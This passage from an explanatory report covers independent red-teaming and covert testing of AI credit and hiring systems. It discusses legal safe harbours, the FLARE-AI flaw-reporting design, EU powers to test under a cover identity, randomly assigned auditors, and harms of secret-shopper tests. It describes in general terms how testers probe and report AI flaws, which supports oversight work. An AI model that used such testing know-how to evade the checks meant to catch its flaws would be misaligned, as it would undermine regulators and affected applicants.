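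The second promise matters because a ban can end a study without any lawsuit. Some companies already invite applications from outside testers or give them free use of a model. The proposal supports these programs but aims to make research less dependent on a company's goodwill, because a company that picks its testers can pass over anyone likely to embarrass it.

HackerOne, the bug bounty platform, introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the 2022 policy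 had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

The largest AI developers have kept more control. OpenAI vets the members of its red-team network and decides who works on what. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is needed to prove a flaw exists, and to agree with the company on when to publish.

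Companies have reasonable grounds for some of these limits. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher. The lender would have trouble telling a red-teamer's forged payslip from a fraudster's. Secrecy is harder to justify for findings of bias, which rarely help an attacker.

To distinguish testers from criminals, the lender could ask testers to lodge a sealed plan with a university or regulator before they begin. The plan would list the invented names and the dates of the test. If the fraud team later caught one of the applications, the tester could use the plan to prove that it was part of a study. Because the plan was sealed, loan officers wouldn't have known about the test in advance.

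### Where to send a report

A tester who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. Suppose an outsider testing a lender's system discovers that the widely used language model behind it invents missed payments when it summarises bank statements. The model's developer should be told, and so should the lender and every other company that uses the model for the same job.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing channels. The reporting forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and the rest might deter an employee who fears for their job or a tester who has broken a website's terms. Nine of the 12 allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.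 The team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both companies' models.

Between June and August 2025, researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and HackerOne. People who submit reports wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. A developer may need to know the model's version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product, but most forms have a field only for the model's name.

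The researchers' system, also called FLARE-AI, tries to satisfy both groups. Reporters first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because even possessing such material may be illegal, the system directs those reporters to the proper authorities instead of accepting it. For other flaws, reporters see only the follow-up questions that apply. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

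FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that computers can read. The reporter can download it and keep it private, or send it to several recipients at once from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report centrally by default. This reduces the danger that a collection of unrepaired flaws will attract hackers, though each copy still needs protection.

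Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to try early versions of the form with real flaws they had found, and used their comments to improve it. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Most of the people they consulted were in North America or Europe. The recipients they describe are mainly organisations that build models or track flaws, so a lender that only uses a model might not hear about a flaw unless the reporter or the developer contacts it.

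Sending a report to ten organisations doesn't oblige any of them to act. FLARE-AI does not format reports for particular regulators, and company bounties often exclude reports of wrong or unfair decisions. An authority with legal powers can do more than either.

### Official testers under a false name

Governments can test covertly with less legal risk than private researchers. In the US, for example, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigations by law-enforcement agencies. But the agency that runs a test can't always order changes to the system. After auditors from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) enrolled fictitious people in health insurance, the GAO could only recommend stronger checks.

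EU law connects testing to enforcement more directly. Article 14 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to let their market-surveillance authorities, which check that products obey EU rules, obtain samples "under a cover identity" and reverse-engineer them. The authorities can also demand technical documents and make unannounced inspections. Member states may require them to get court approval first, and any use of the powers must be proportionate to the likely harm.

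Article 74 of the EU's AI Act extends this regime to AI systems by treating them as products, and applies the rules to organisations that use the systems as well as those that sell them. Authorities may obtain samples and inspect systems remotely. For a bank's credit model, the responsible authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

An official could therefore pose as a small employer and buy a résumé-screening program. It is less clear whether they could use the same power to apply for a loan under an invented name, because that would obtain a decision rather than a copy of the system. The rule was written for goods such as toys, where the sample is the product itself. A supervisor might have to rely on other powers under national law for a full secret-shopper test.

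If an authority finds that a product endangers users or breaks EU rules, it must require the responsible company to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company doesn't, the authority must make sure the product is withdrawn, recalled, banned or restricted. The authority must state the exact grounds for its order and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing it. It would therefore need a precise record of what its testers submitted and what the system returned.

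Outsiders can contribute to such a case because authorities may use any information or finding as evidence in their investigations. If a campaign group sent a supervisor the results of 400 paired applications to the lender, the supervisor could use them and repeat part of the test itself.

Many of the duties that an authority would enforce against a credit model do not apply yet. The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even then, a private lender's existing model may be exempt until its design changes significantly. Discrimination and data protection laws apply in the meantime.

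### Testers whom the company pays

Authorities and customers often have to rely on tests commissioned by the company being tested. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, shows how badly such tests can fail and how to improve them. Many industrial plants there must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high readings may lose a customer.

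Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual audit arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random share of the auditors' measurements (back-checks). In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

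Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The true figure was 59 per cent, according to the back-checks. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

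The plants with the new arrangement also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts, and they had good reason to, because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure. The same honest readings might have achieved little if only the plants' own managers had received them.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks or central payment. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI decision system. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, but nobody can repeat a red team's search exactly, and two honest testers may disagree about what counts as unfair.

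Even so, the result is a strong reason to distrust a clean report from a tester whom the lender chose, paid and could replace. A red team that wants another contract could, without lying, spend its week on the payslip reader and leave the appeal route for next year. The conflict is serious when the lender shows the report to a regulator as evidence that the system is fit for use, but less so when it hires testers only to help it find flaws, because it then has more reason to want bad news.

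A regulator could copy the Gujarat arrangement by collecting fees from lenders, assigning approved testing firms at random, and having a second firm repeat one test in five on the same version of the software. To check a red team, the regulator could secretly plant ten known flaws in a test copy of the lender's system. A team that reported eight of them would show that it was both searching and reporting. If the team reported only one, the regulator would have good reason to examine its logs.

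EU product law already includes some of these safeguards. The Commission can designate official testing laboratories, which may work only for public authorities and similar bodies. Member states can also let authorities recover the cost of testing from companies whose products break the rules, so these companies pay for the tests without choosing the tester.

### What covert tests cost other people

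An independent tester can still harm people who never agreed to take part. A loan officer may spend half an hour on an invented application while real applicants wait. If testers send the lender 800 applications and a quarter go to officers, who spend 20 minutes on each, the test uses about 67 hours of their time. Testers can reduce this burden by calculating beforehand how many pairs of applications they need and withdrawing each application as soon as they have a decision.

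Secret-shopper tests can use up scarce services as well as staff time. A tester posing as a patient may take the last appointment of the day, and one posing as a prospective tenant may delay a viewing for somebody who needs a home. Testers should avoid this where they can, for example by visiting a clinic at a quiet time, even though the results will then show less about how it copes when busy.

For their study of hiring sites, Wilson and Mislove agreed to pay any fees the sites charged. They also promised to label every invented advertisement and profile as fake, so that nobody would waste time applying for a job that didn't exist. Such labels would ruin a test of the lender's summaries, because the language model would read them along with the rest of the file.

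Invented cases can also contaminate the records a company uses to train its next model. The lender receives 50,000 applications a year, so 800 invented ones are less than 2 per cent. But suppose 400 of them have names common in a minority group that sends the lender only 2,000 real applications a year. One in six of the group's records would then be false. If the testers always withdrew after approval, a model trained on those records might predict that people in the group rarely take the loans they are offered. Testers should therefore give the lender a list of the invented applications after the test so that it can delete them.

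It is hard to get consent for a covert test without spoiling it. One compromise is to tell staff that tests will happen without saying which cases are tests, as researchers did with the New Jersey medical practices. The lender could put such a notice in its officers' contracts. Landlords and employers in a discrimination study usually get no warning. In the United States, a research ethics board can waive consent if the study poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. A board approved Wilson's research. A bounty hunter or a company's own testers may have no such board to stop a bad plan.

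Deception does more harm if the organiser uses the results to punish individuals. A single pair of applications is weak evidence, so a lender that disciplined an officer over one pair would often punish the wrong person. Researchers can avoid this by publishing only combined results, but a regulator enforcing the law may have to name the lender, and sometimes the officer. Before naming them, the regulator should collect enough evidence to justify it and let them respond.
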